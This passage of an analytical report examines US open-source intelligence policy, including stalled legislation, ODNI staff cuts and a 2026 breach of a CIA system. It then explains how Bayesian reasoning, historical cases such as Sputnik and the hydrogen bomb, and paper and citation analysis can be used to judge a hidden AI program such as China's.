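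The companies stood to gain from a law that encouraged agencies to use their kind of product. That is a reason for caution about their enthusiasm, but it doesn't refute the argument about AI. Audits and quarterly briefings would also have exposed vendors to more scrutiny.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images, wanted an exemption. Brandon McKee, who worked for a group that supported the bill, told the reporter he was surprised, because he thought the agency would benefit. A Senate aide said the Defense Department as a whole was also opposed, along with other agencies the aide did not name.

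The agencies' reasons are uncertain, though Defense One suggests they may have feared losing control over missions, budgets or legal authorities. That would make sense for NGA in particular, because a single overseer for commercial data could have had a say in purchases of satellite images, which NGA regards as its own specialty.

Congress left the OSINT reforms out of the final law. The Senate's version had no equivalent provisions, so House negotiators would have had to persuade senators to add them over the Pentagon's objections. It is unclear which objection mattered most.

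### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House committee tried again on 20 July 2026 with a bill that would require the DNI to give Congress specific figures for OSINT spending. According to Federal News Network, these would include the number of civilian and military staff with OSINT duties, in full-time equivalents, for each program and for the whole intelligence community. An analyst who spent two days a week on open sources would count as 0.4 of a person, provided the agency recognized the work as an OSINT duty.

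The Senate committee's report puts the administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program at $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027, but no public breakdown shows the share for open sources. Even if figures for that share remained classified, Congress could at least test Barrett's claim of a "lost decade" against those for later years.

A House Intelligence Committee summary (2026) lists several other open-source measures, including an evaluation of AI tools. The committee also wants to enforce restrictions that stop satellite companies with government contracts from releasing sensitive images that could harm national security. Journalists and academics buy images of foreign sites from some of the same companies, so a broad reading of "sensitive" could reduce the number of images available to them.

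The last available records show no vote by the full House on the bill, H.R. 9624. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the committee's voice vote on 20 July as the last action. The measures will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them by then, either as a separate bill or as part of a larger one.

The Senate committee's bill has titles on ODNI, the CIA, the other agencies and AI, but none of them deals with OSINT. One section would abolish the legal basis for the intelligence community's chief data officer, whose counterparts in the agencies were supposed to help coordinate data purchases under the 2024 strategy. It would also repeal a foreign languages program. Agencies could continue both kinds of work without a statute, but they would no longer have to.

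### The cuts at ODNI

ODNI's ability to carry out the strategy also shrank. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, who had succeeded Haines as DNI, announced plans to cut the office's annual budget by more than $700 million, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*. The office said more than 500 employees had already left since she took over.

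Gabbard left in June 2026. President Trump then told her temporary replacement, William Pulte, to shrink the office significantly, according to The Washington Times (2026). MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* describes a proposal by Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, to cap the staff at 650. The office had historically employed between 1,600 and 2,000 people.

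Jay Clayton took over as DNI on 3 August. Shortly before that, Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who had also worked in Trump's White House, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that neither Clayton nor the administration had explained what the office should do, "other than it should be smaller".

The effect on open-source work is hard to establish. An organization chart dated 27 May 2025 (ODNI, 2025) shows an Open Source Intelligence Executive, but the chart predates Gabbard's announcement of the reorganization, and it is unclear whether the post survived. If it did not, the strategy has lost the official who was supposed to coordinate policy and keep military and civilian agencies aligned.

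Most of the translating and searching happens outside ODNI. The Open Source Enterprise belongs to the CIA, so a layoff at ODNI doesn't directly remove any Chinese-language translators. The greater risk is that agencies go back to buying and collecting separately because nobody has the time or authority to coordinate them. Cotton's cap would also leave fewer people to compile the budget and staffing figures that the House wants.

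The strategy's own period ends this month. It is unclear whether ODNI has written a successor, or whether the present leadership wants one.

### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, news organizations reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI used to analyze open-source material. A source quoted in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) said the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks. *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the problem had been resolved, but that it was unclear who the hackers were or what information they had compromised. The hackers may also have reached information at other agencies, according to *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026).

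Some reports alleged that the hackers used ARTEX, a Chinese-made platform that connects a language model to automated hacking tools. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) notes that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed this. Its use would not show that the Chinese government was responsible, since people outside China may also use the platform.

Ben Bernstein, who works at the security company Huntress, told Starks that stealing this information is valuable, even though it was already public, because it shows what analysts search for and which topics they follow, which reveals American priorities and blind spots. He added that the systems that hold this information are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

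A search history can reveal even more when a secret source has guided the search. If a CIA informant mentions an obscure but public tender for a computing center and an analyst looks it up the next morning, the timing of the search is a clue to the informant's identity. Someone who obtained the log could ask who knew about the project, take down the tender, or leave it up and change the next one. Questions to an AI tool could be more revealing than search keywords, because people often explain what they are trying to find out.

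The breach complicates the 2024 strategy, though there is no public evidence that the strategy caused it. ODNI wanted shared platforms, a central catalog and a single system showing many agencies' unanswered questions. These would save money and prevent duplication, but each would also give an intruder a broader view of what the United States was trying to learn. Agencies can reduce this risk by deleting old search records, separating users' accounts or keeping the most revealing lists on classified networks. Each step makes it somewhat harder to share information, audit activity or measure use.

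### Which goals have advanced

The clearest public progress is in tradecraft. In December 2024, nine months after the strategy, ODNI issued rules for citing open material that set a common standard for all agencies. The rules should help readers trace a claim about a Chinese laboratory to its source. Evidence that agencies have trained more people, or trained them better, is much harder to find.

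Agencies have also continued to adopt new tools. Edwards (2026), in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*, reported that DIA had expanded its use of AI and OSINT to help analysts handle growing volumes of data. But it would take published accuracy tests to show that the tools had improved the agency's judgments.

The evidence of progress on data purchases is weaker. Agencies have had a policy framework for commercial data since 2024, but that does not show they have a working catalog. In July 2026 the House committee was still proposing measures to reduce duplication and improve sharing, which suggests it did not think agencies had solved the problem.

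Joint collection management has the least public evidence of progress. The House committee's 2026 bill would still have agencies integrate OSINT into their collection management. Another draft amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, would have required an assessment of open-source capabilities across the intelligence community, including gaps in staff, technology and data. In March 2024, ODNI had described a baseline and a gap analysis as the foundation for joint collection. Officials may have completed both in secret, but the amendment suggests that its sponsor either hadn't seen them or wasn't satisfied with them.

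## How public evidence bears on a hidden program

People outside an AI program mostly see its by-products, such as papers, released models, job advertisements and buildings. To judge the program from these, an analyst needs a precise question and a way to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Five questions about a program

"How far behind is China?" sounds like a single question, but the state of a program is really five:

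- **Best internal model:** What can the program's most capable model do, whether or not anyone outside has used it?
- **Computing capacity:** How many operations can its chips perform in a month, including chips it rents abroad?
- **Skilled people:** How many of its staff could design and manage a large training run, and are they staying?
- **Government and military use:** Which agencies use which models, and for what work?
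- **Plans:** What do the program's leaders intend to build or deploy, and by when?

The answers can differ widely. A laboratory may have an excellent model but too few chips to offer it to many users. An army may run an old model on thousands of machines while the country's best model belongs to a company the army has never dealt with. The answers also go out of date at different speeds. Leaders can change a plan in an afternoon, but computing capacity changes over months or years because it requires new buildings and power lines.

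Each question also needs terms defined precisely enough that later evidence could refute an answer. An analyst could ask whether the rival's best internal model can do what the best model anywhere could do three months ago, rather than whether the rival is "close to the frontier," which is too vague to refute.

### Indicators and likelihood ratios

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if one hypothesis about a program is true than if another is. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says how to use it:

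$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the evidence. The left side is the odds on $H$ after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is within three months of the frontier. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rival then publishes a strong paper. The analyst thinks a program that close would publish such a paper with probability 0.6, and a program further behind with probability 0.4. The analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.5, which raises them to 0.64, or a probability of 39 percent. The change is modest because programs that are further behind publish strong papers too.

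Next the rival releases an impressive model. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.8 if the rival is close and 0.2 if it isn't, a ratio of 4, and the estimate rises to 72 percent. Then a colleague points out that a weaker laboratory could have produced the model by distillation, so the analyst raises the 0.2 to 0.4. The ratio falls to 2, and the estimate falls to 56 percent.

Nobody can measure that 0.4, so reporting a range of 56 to 72 percent would be more honest than reporting either figure alone. The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who began at 10 percent would end at 40 percent with the higher ratio and 25 percent with the lower one. Analysts can't settle such a disagreement with arithmetic, but they can use it to tell whether they disagree about the release or already disagreed before they saw it.

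### Reports that share a source

Ratios can be multiplied only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. If the strong paper described the same model that the rival later released, anyone who had read the paper would already have half expected the release, so the release's ratio should be much closer to 1.

This mistake is easy to make with news reports. Suppose three websites report that the rival has caught up, all relying on the same anonymous engineer. If the engineer's claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it raises a 30 percent probability to 39 percent. An analyst who counts the three reports separately will multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and arrive at 59 percent, which is 20 points too high.

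A useful test of whether reports are independent is whether one mistake could have produced them all. If three reports rely on the same engineer and the engineer lied, all three are worthless. Dependence can also be partial, as when two research groups visit different sites but use the same faulty estimate of how much power a chip draws.

### When silence is evidence

The absence of a paper also has a likelihood ratio. If a strong paper would have raised the analyst's estimate from 30 to 39 percent, its absence over the same period should lower the estimate, in this case to 22 percent. People tend to forget this downward adjustment. An analyst who treats papers as proof of progress and a lack of papers as proof of secret progress has a theory that no evidence could count against.

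Silence can be good evidence of secrecy, depending on how often the group published before. A team that published every month is much more likely to stop if it has moved to secret work than if nothing has changed. For a team that published once every two years, a few months without a paper are almost no evidence. The analyst also has to have searched the places where the papers would have appeared.

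A famous example is the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov's inference about the atomic bomb. In 1940 he had helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without an outside trigger. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He concluded that the Germans and the Anglo-American allies must all be working on a bomb. By then he was a lieutenant in a reconnaissance squadron. He wrote about his suspicions to several scientists and officials, and to Stalin, according to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*.

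Papers on uranium had appeared regularly before the war, so the gap needed an explanation. The war may have taken physicists away from their usual research, but that should have reduced the number of papers in neighboring fields too, and a reader can check whether it did.

Voluntary caution is harder to rule out as an explanation for the missing papers. In early 1939, before any government had a large bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade colleagues to withhold fission results. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* records that Western countries banned such publications once the war had begun. A country might impose such a ban because it is building a bomb or because it fears an enemy will, and the journals would look the same in both cases. The missing papers were therefore strong evidence that foreign physicists took a bomb seriously, and somewhat weaker evidence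 that anyone was building one.

Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States. Germany also had a uranium project, but it never came close to a weapon, and he couldn't have learned that from an absence of papers. In terms of the five questions, he had found evidence of military interest but not of how far any country had got.

A year earlier, papers that did appear had supported a different conclusion, that a bomb might be feasible. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) cited recent research, most of it published abroad, as showing that a chain reaction was possible in one type of uranium. Flyorov's conclusion was about other countries, which seemed to think a bomb might be feasible.

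Neither man's letters are likely to have started the Soviet bomb project. Spies had reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits those secret reports with making the Kremlin take more interest in its nuclear scientists. Flyorov presumably knew nothing about them, so an official who saw both the reports and his letter would have been right to count the letter as independent evidence for the same conclusion.

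### Share prices and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know what material fueled the new hydrogen bomb. Their colleagues in physics and engineering would not tell them. Armen Alchian, one of the economists, used a government yearbook to find which companies made the likely metals, then followed their share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America rose while the others hardly moved. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it.

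He had correctly picked lithium. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded its first bomb fueled by lithium deuteride. This compound is a solid, so it is much easier to put in an aircraft than the extremely cold liquid fuel in the first hydrogen device.

What Alchian saw is less clear, because the memo is lost. Decades later he remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, looked up the prices in old newspapers and found a much smaller rise. The stock began 1953 at $5.25, fell to $3.50 in mid-September and ended the year at $5.125. It reached $13.125 on 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Alchian may have confused the months or written the memo later than he thought.

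Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether the rise in late 1953 was large enough to mean anything. The method is called an event study. For each week $t$, the analyst subtracts the return the stock would normally have earned, $\hat{R}_t$, from the return it did earn, $R_t$, and adds up the differences:

$$\text{CAR} = \sum_t (R_t - \hat{R}_t)$$

Struby needed no inside information to find that Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. Struby took the average return from January to July 1953 as normal.

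The result is rather fragile, though. When Struby ended the "normal" period in June instead of July, the result was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. When he also used prices from the rest of 1954 to estimate normal returns, the cumulative abnormal return was mostly insignificant until the end of March, after the test. He notes that those later prices may themselves reflect the bomb, which would make them a poor guide to normal returns.

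The share price may instead have risen because some shareholders knew the company's results in advance. On 30 November 1953 the company reported revenue per share for the first three quarters that was eight times the previous year's. If it was selling more lithium for grease and ceramics, the price rise had nothing to do with bombs. But if the government was buying the lithium, the bomb program could explain both the revenue and the price rise. This is quite plausible, since the Atomic Energy Commission had secretly agreed in 1951 to start producing lithium fuel.

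Investors may simply have read about lithium in a magazine. The September 1952 issue of *Popular Science* described lithium as important for making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear bombs, and speculated that lithium might go into the bomb itself. An analyst who treated the article and the share price as separate evidence for lithium could have been counting one journalist's guess twice. But the price didn't start to climb until a year after the article, which makes this less likely.

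Alchian's question was easier than most questions about a foreign program because he had only a few candidates, and a fairly weak indicator can identify a favorite when the list is short and complete. Suppose each of four metals has a 25 percent chance of being the fuel, and a producer's shares are three times as likely to rise if its metal is the fuel as if another metal is. With these numbers, which are also invented, a single rise in a lithium producer's shares raises lithium to 50 percent and lowers the others to about 17 percent each.

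It could not have shown him how well lithium would work. Even the bomb's designers were wrong about that, because they had overlooked a reaction in the more common form of lithium. They expected Castle Bravo to explode with a force of five or six megatons, but the force was 15 megatons.

People still tell these two stories because Flyorov and Alchian were right. Nobody has counted the physicists who noticed a gap in the journals that meant nothing, or the economists who picked the wrong stock, so neither case can show how often such reasoning succeeds.

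### Soviet publications before Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The American public was shocked, and newspapers accused the CIA of missing it. Ryan and Keeley argue in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the agency had kept President Eisenhower well informed. Their article appeared in the CIA's own journal, but it includes plenty of evidence that doesn't flatter the agency.

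Soviet scientists had been talking about satellites for years. In December 1953 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences said a satellite was becoming practical. In April 1955 a Moscow newspaper announced a commission on interplanetary space. CIA analysts later cited it as a sign that the Soviets were serious about building a satellite.

They were wrong about what the commission meant. Siddiqi's *Sputnik remembered* (2017) used Russian archives to show that the commission had no authority to build anything and existed mainly so that scientists could write about space in the press. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles, had been placing such articles to win support from his own government. The Soviet Union had no plan to launch a satellite when the announcement appeared.

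The Soviet Union soon had a satellite program, partly because of how each side read the other's newspapers. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite, partly, though not mainly, because it worried that the Soviets would launch one. Korolev then wrote to the Soviet leaders to ask for a program of their own. He attached a folder of translated American articles reporting that the United States was giving its satellite priority, and on 8 August the Politburo approved his project.

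Many of those articles probably traced back to the White House announcement, so a large number of them was hardly better evidence than a few. They were also misleading, since Eisenhower gave the satellite lower priority than military missiles and did not think he was in a race.

Something similar happened in September 1956, when the US Army tested a missile whose top stage was a dummy full of sand. The news reached Korolev as a report of a failed attempt to launch a satellite. He was already worried about delays to the large scientific satellite his engineers were building, and he switched to a simple metal sphere with a radio inside, which became Sputnik 1. An estimate of a rival's plans can change those plans if the rival hears about it, even in garbled form. This makes the question about plans the hardest of the five to answer from public evidence.

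American estimates of Soviet capability were better. In December 1955, the CIA and other agencies estimated that the Soviets could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958. In March 1957, they said it was possible that year. CIA scientists had earlier suggested early 1957, which seems too early, because the Soviets did not report a successful flight of the kind of rocket needed until August.

Analysts did worse when they read a lot into single remarks. Soviet delegates at a 1956 conference spoke of 12 to 14 satellites, and CIA analysts inferred a program perhaps twice the size of the American one. The Soviet program for the period had four satellites. The delegates also joked that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes of launch. The analysts wrote that the joke "undoubtedly" referred to radar watching the Kapustin Yar missile range, and took it as the first sign that the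 launch would be from there. Sputnik was launched from Tyuratam, a newer site far to the east.

CIA analysts were more careful with Leonid Sedov, a senior Soviet space scientist who said in April 1956 that the satellites might not be ready in time. An agency memo noted that he might be admitting to real difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. A remark that fits both explanations about equally well has a likelihood ratio near 1, so the agency was sensible not to change its estimate much.

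By the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist was telling the press that the satellite launch would come within months. The CIA also had secret evidence of activity at Soviet missile sites, including photographs of Tyuratam from U-2 spy planes, but could not tell whether the Soviets were preparing a satellite or a missile test. On 30 September the agency published a report on a conference in Washington where a Soviet scientist had said the satellite was still undergoing tests. The launch came four days later, on the last day of the conference.

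In its own 1958 review, the CIA recalled being proud when Sputnik confirmed its estimate, then acknowledged, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." The agency had estimated only that they could launch one, and the timing of the launch happened to match the estimate.

### What Soviet journals were good for

The most precise public information about Sputnik appeared in the Soviet hobby magazine *Radio*, which printed details of the satellite's signals in June 1957 so that amateurs could listen for them. It gave a power of about one watt and frequencies of about 20 and 40 megacycles. The frequencies were correct; Siddiqi gives the actual values as 20.005 and 40.003.

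Before Sputnik, American tracking stations expected satellites to transmit at 108 megacycles, the frequency scientists had agreed on. The Soviets chose a different frequency, and information about the change was on sale in Moscow four months before the launch. *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, a declassified internal NSA article, concedes that Americans failed to act on the change and perhaps never noticed it.

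*Radio* was more reliable than Korolev's newspaper articles because its readers were going to use what it printed. Korolev's team wanted amateurs to track the satellite, which they couldn't have done with a false frequency. The newspaper articles would serve Korolev's aims whether or not the commission they described did any work. A text's purpose is often a better guide to its likelihood ratio than how official it looks.

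The NSA article makes a similar argument about Soviet technical journals in general. Engineers wrote them for other engineers and had little reason to mislead, so readers could rely on them if they allowed for a small "bragging factor". That seems right for descriptions of equipment. The journals' overall value to NSA is harder to judge because the agency has censored most of the examples.

After Sputnik, American officials read this literature much more closely. Several Soviet communications journals were available in complete English translation, and an Air Force unit at the Library of Congress summarized articles on electronics. *Behind the Sputniks* (Krieger, 1957) surveyed Soviet research and ideas on spaceflight from the turn of the century to the launch.

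CIA officers also wrote about the method. J. J. Bagnall in 1958 and David Moore in 1963 described using Soviet books, periodicals, broadcasts and "gray literature", documents neither quite public nor quite secret. They also relied on émigrés' accounts, some of which would now count as human intelligence. According to Pulju's summary, they complained that there were too few translators, that the sources were scattered, and that it was hard to check whether a document was accurate. These complaints would be familiar to anyone who studies Chinese AI. Herman Croom in 1969 and Gail Solin in 1975 thought the main requirement was deep expertise, because a reader without it couldn't separate information from propaganda.

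Expertise could not make up for what the Soviet government kept out of print. The February 1957 decree approving Sputnik allowed the Academy of Sciences to publicize satellites in general terms but prohibited any disclosure about the rocket. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, later recalled that the president had been worrying about the rocket for several years and had not seen the satellite itself as a threat.

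## Research papers and patents

The officers who read Soviet journals complained of too few translators, whereas analysts of Chinese AI have more papers than anyone could read, even counting only those in English. Researchers worldwide published about 258,000 English-language AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey. At least 17.8 percent, or about 46,000, had an author in China. Analysts either choose a few hundred papers to read closely or count all the papers and their citations.

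### Choosing what to read

William Hannas, once the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, took the first approach with three colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group known as CSET. Their 2023 study asked whether Chinese scientists were really working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can. China's government had named general AI as a goal in 2017. The method has eight steps:

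1. List search terms in Chinese and English. The team divided the subject into a dozen topics, such as memory, perception and robotics, and tested whether translated terms were authentic.
2. Run the terms through journal databases and the internet. The databases included CNKI, a large collection of Chinese journals. This produced some 500 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.
3. Have experts discard papers that don't belong, such as pure neuroscience.
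4. Search again using details of the remaining papers, such as their authors, laboratories and funding codes. This can double the number of papers.
5. Merge the results and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess what the papers contain and how good they are.
7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

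The team ended up with 850 papers. To decide whose authors deserved a second search, it gave each early paper a score:

$$S = 2E + J + F + C + D$$

Each letter is 1 if the paper passes a test and 0 if it fails. $E$ means that the team's expert considered the paper significant, and $F$ means that a national-level Chinese body funded it. $J$, $C$ and $D$ mean that it ranked in the top half for journal standing, citations and downloads. A paper needed 3 points, so the expert's approval was not quite enough by itself, and a paper the expert did not consider significant could still qualify on funding, journal and citations. The team used the rule to save time. The rule favors established scientists, because a new group with no national grant and an obscure journal has fewer ways to reach 3.

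One team trying to identify Chinese authors had the most trouble with English-language papers. A name in Chinese characters identifies a person far more precisely than its alphabetic spelling, which can stand for many different names. Some journals shorten the spelling further, so that Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, becomes "Zhu, S." The team could not match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to names in Chinese characters. Such failures can distort any count of a country's skilled people, because one scientist may be counted as two, or several as one.

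### What CSET's surveys found

The team concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. The papers covered every topic on the team's list, and their authors included prominent scientists who had spoken publicly about the goal.

The number 850 makes this evidence look stronger than it is. China was publishing tens of thousands of AI papers a year, so anyone looking for work on memory, perception and planning was almost certain to find hundreds, whether or not there was a serious push toward AGI. A matching search of American papers would have given a baseline, but the study did not aim to compare countries. The papers do support the narrower claim that scientists who talk about general AI also do related research.

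Some of the other findings need similar care. The team described a broad talent base and recorded 1,760 Chinese authors, but only 245 of them appear on more than one paper. The other 86 percent could include many students and occasional co-authors. The team also attributed 70 percent of the papers to five Beijing institutions by adding up their separate totals, which counts a paper twice if its authors come from two of them. The 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, or about 1,440 entries for 850 papers, so the true share is probably lower, though Beijing would still lead comfortably.

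As a check, the team compared its results with 20 organizations that CSET had identified in 2022, mainly from public statements. Seventeen of them appeared in the papers, with an average of 25.2 papers each. Some overlap was bound to occur because the team had searched for scientists it knew from earlier CSET work and for studies that research institutes featured on their own websites, so the match is not fully independent confirmation.

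CSET has done several such surveys. One in 2020 used 352 machine-selected papers. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) profiled some 30 organizations and proposed a permanent "watchboard" to monitor them. For *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues looked for Chinese research on the faults of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. They found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the rest. From the papers and public statements, they concluded that an influential part of China's AI community doubted that language models alone would lead to general AI and was exploring other designs, some modeled on the brain.

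The authors picked the 24 papers because they fit the description, so the papers illustrate these doubts but can't show how common the doubts are. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin co-wrote one of them, a 2021 paper on controlling what language models write. Tang founded Zhipu and Yang later founded Moonshot, and both companies build large language models. Scientists may publish on a technology's faults because they have given up on it or because they intend to fix it.

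### Citation maps and rankings

A citation map groups papers by the citations between them rather than by keywords. CSET opened its Map of Science to users in October 2021. The map drew on more than 260 million documents and sorted 130 million papers into about 123,000 clusters, averaging roughly a thousand papers each. An analyst who knows one important paper can find related papers even if they use different terms, or look for clusters where the share of Chinese authors is growing. A new subject appears as a cluster only after enough papers on it have cited one another.

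Rankings of "high-impact" research depend on the threshold. Stanford HAI takes the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. Another common measure, the h5-index, is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers from the past five years have at least $h$ citations each.

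One can also compare a country's share of citations with its share of papers:

$$\text{relative impact} = \frac{\text{share of all citations}}{\text{share of all papers}}$$

In Stanford's figures for 2024, China's share of citations divided by its share of papers is 20.6/17.8, or about 1.16. The ratio is 1.76 for Europe and 1.73 for the United States, so China leads in total citations but not in citations per paper. All three ratios can be above 1 because papers from elsewhere, including the 39 percent whose country the database could not identify, attract fewer citations. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses a different citation-based threshold and finds that China has a larger share of high-impact papers than of all papers. That is consistent with a ratio of 1.16, but it doesn't mean that China does better than its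 rivals on this measure.

Citations measure attention, which depends partly on the size and habits of a research community. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had high impact by the h5-index, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. It also found that citations in industry-funded papers were insular, so some of these papers' apparent influence may come from large companies citing one another.

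### Do papers predict good models?

China publishes many more AI papers than the United States, but the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, by Stanford HAI's count. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024, but it is missing from Stanford's chart of notable models, which includes places with only one. The mismatch is even greater for companies, which wrote 11.5 percent of AI papers in 2024 and built 91.6 percent of notable models in 2025. "Notable" is an imperfect stand-in for performance, since the research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and counts high citation rates as one reason to include a model.

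Of the 12 Chinese institutions with the most AGI-related papers in CSET's 2023 ranking, only Tsinghua University is also among the organizations that Stanford lists as leading producers of notable models in 2025. Alibaba produced the most notable models of any Chinese developer, with 11, followed by DeepSeek and Tsinghua with 4 each. The comparison is rough and slightly unfair, because CSET was looking for research on human-like cognition and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023. Still, an analyst who used the ranking to decide which organizations to watch would have chosen mostly the wrong ones. CSET's 2022 survey, which also drew on company announcements, did better by putting Baidu and Alibaba at the top of its list of mainstream developers.

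A direct test would compare laboratories' paper counts with their models' scores a year or two later. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* instead tests whether one country's past share of publications improves forecasts of another's, and finds that the American share helps to predict the Chinese one. This is little help in estimating how good a model is. For now, the mismatches in Stanford's data are probably a better guide, and they suggest that paper counts predict very little.

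### Methods, partners and hardware

Individual papers are more useful than totals. A paper that describes a training method in enough detail for others to repeat it is strong evidence that its authors have the method. Papers also reveal partnerships. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Alibaba often publishes with Zhejiang University, so the university is a reasonable place to look for the company's future staff. CSET's 850 papers included 66 with a US affiliation. The University of California, Los Angeles, accounted for 28 affiliation claims because Zhu Songchun ran a research center there until 2020.

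Papers sometimes mention hardware, but not as often or as accurately as analysts would like. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models for the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The language model found a number in only 16.5 percent of the papers. The true figure is probably higher, because in a set of 312 papers, human readers found GPU numbers in 172 and the language model found them in 116. If it missed a third of the numbers across all 6,517 papers, about a quarter of those papers contain one.

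Hao and colleagues then asked the papers' first authors how many GPUs they had actually used. For the 140 papers with both a reported figure and an author's answer, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, 15 percent had used fewer, and the rest had reported correctly. The usual reason for underreporting was harmless, since researchers leave out failed or secondary experiments and describe only the main setup. A hardware figure in a paper is therefore better read as a minimum. However, the median accepted paper used four GPUs and most of the surveyed authors were academics, so the survey can't show how candid a company is about a cluster of ten thousand GPUs.

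### Checking a technical report

Companies often announce a model with a technical report, which they post online without outside review. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model is a useful example because it contains many numbers. According to DeepSeek, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours.

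The $6ND$ approximation needs only the active parameters, since the others do no work on a given token:

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each chip. That is around a third of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or a sixth of its top speed in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are believable. With 2,048 chips, the run would have taken 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months.

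The figures are consistent, but they all come from DeepSeek. If the company had reported half the true number of tokens and half the true chip-hours, the calculated speed per chip would have been the same. The calculation can reveal a careless error or a crude exaggeration, but not false figures chosen to be consistent.

Outsiders can check some of DeepSeek's claims much more reliably than others. The company released the model's parameters, so anyone can count them, confirm how many are active and rerun the benchmarks. Other laboratories can try the training techniques on smaller models. Outsiders cannot confirm how many tokens the model was trained on, what was in the training data, or how many chips the company used and for how long. The widely reported low cost figure depends on those unconfirmed chip-hours.

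### Late and missing papers

Publication lag is a serious problem when judging whether a rival is within three months of the frontier. The projects in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted a median of about four months, not counting peer review. CSET's 2023 study relied on papers with an average date of 2021. Academics may also test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes to measure this by comparing the models in academic studies with the best one available on the day of the evaluation, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. An analyst should make the same comparison before treating a paper's results as current.

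Companies also hold results back. In the sample used by *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), 4.7 percent of purely industrial AI studies were fully published, compared with 14.3 percent of mixed studies and 23.2 percent of academic ones. These figures leave out work that companies never wrote up. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) followed five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Its explanation is that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, companies' conference papers have become a worse guide to their main products.

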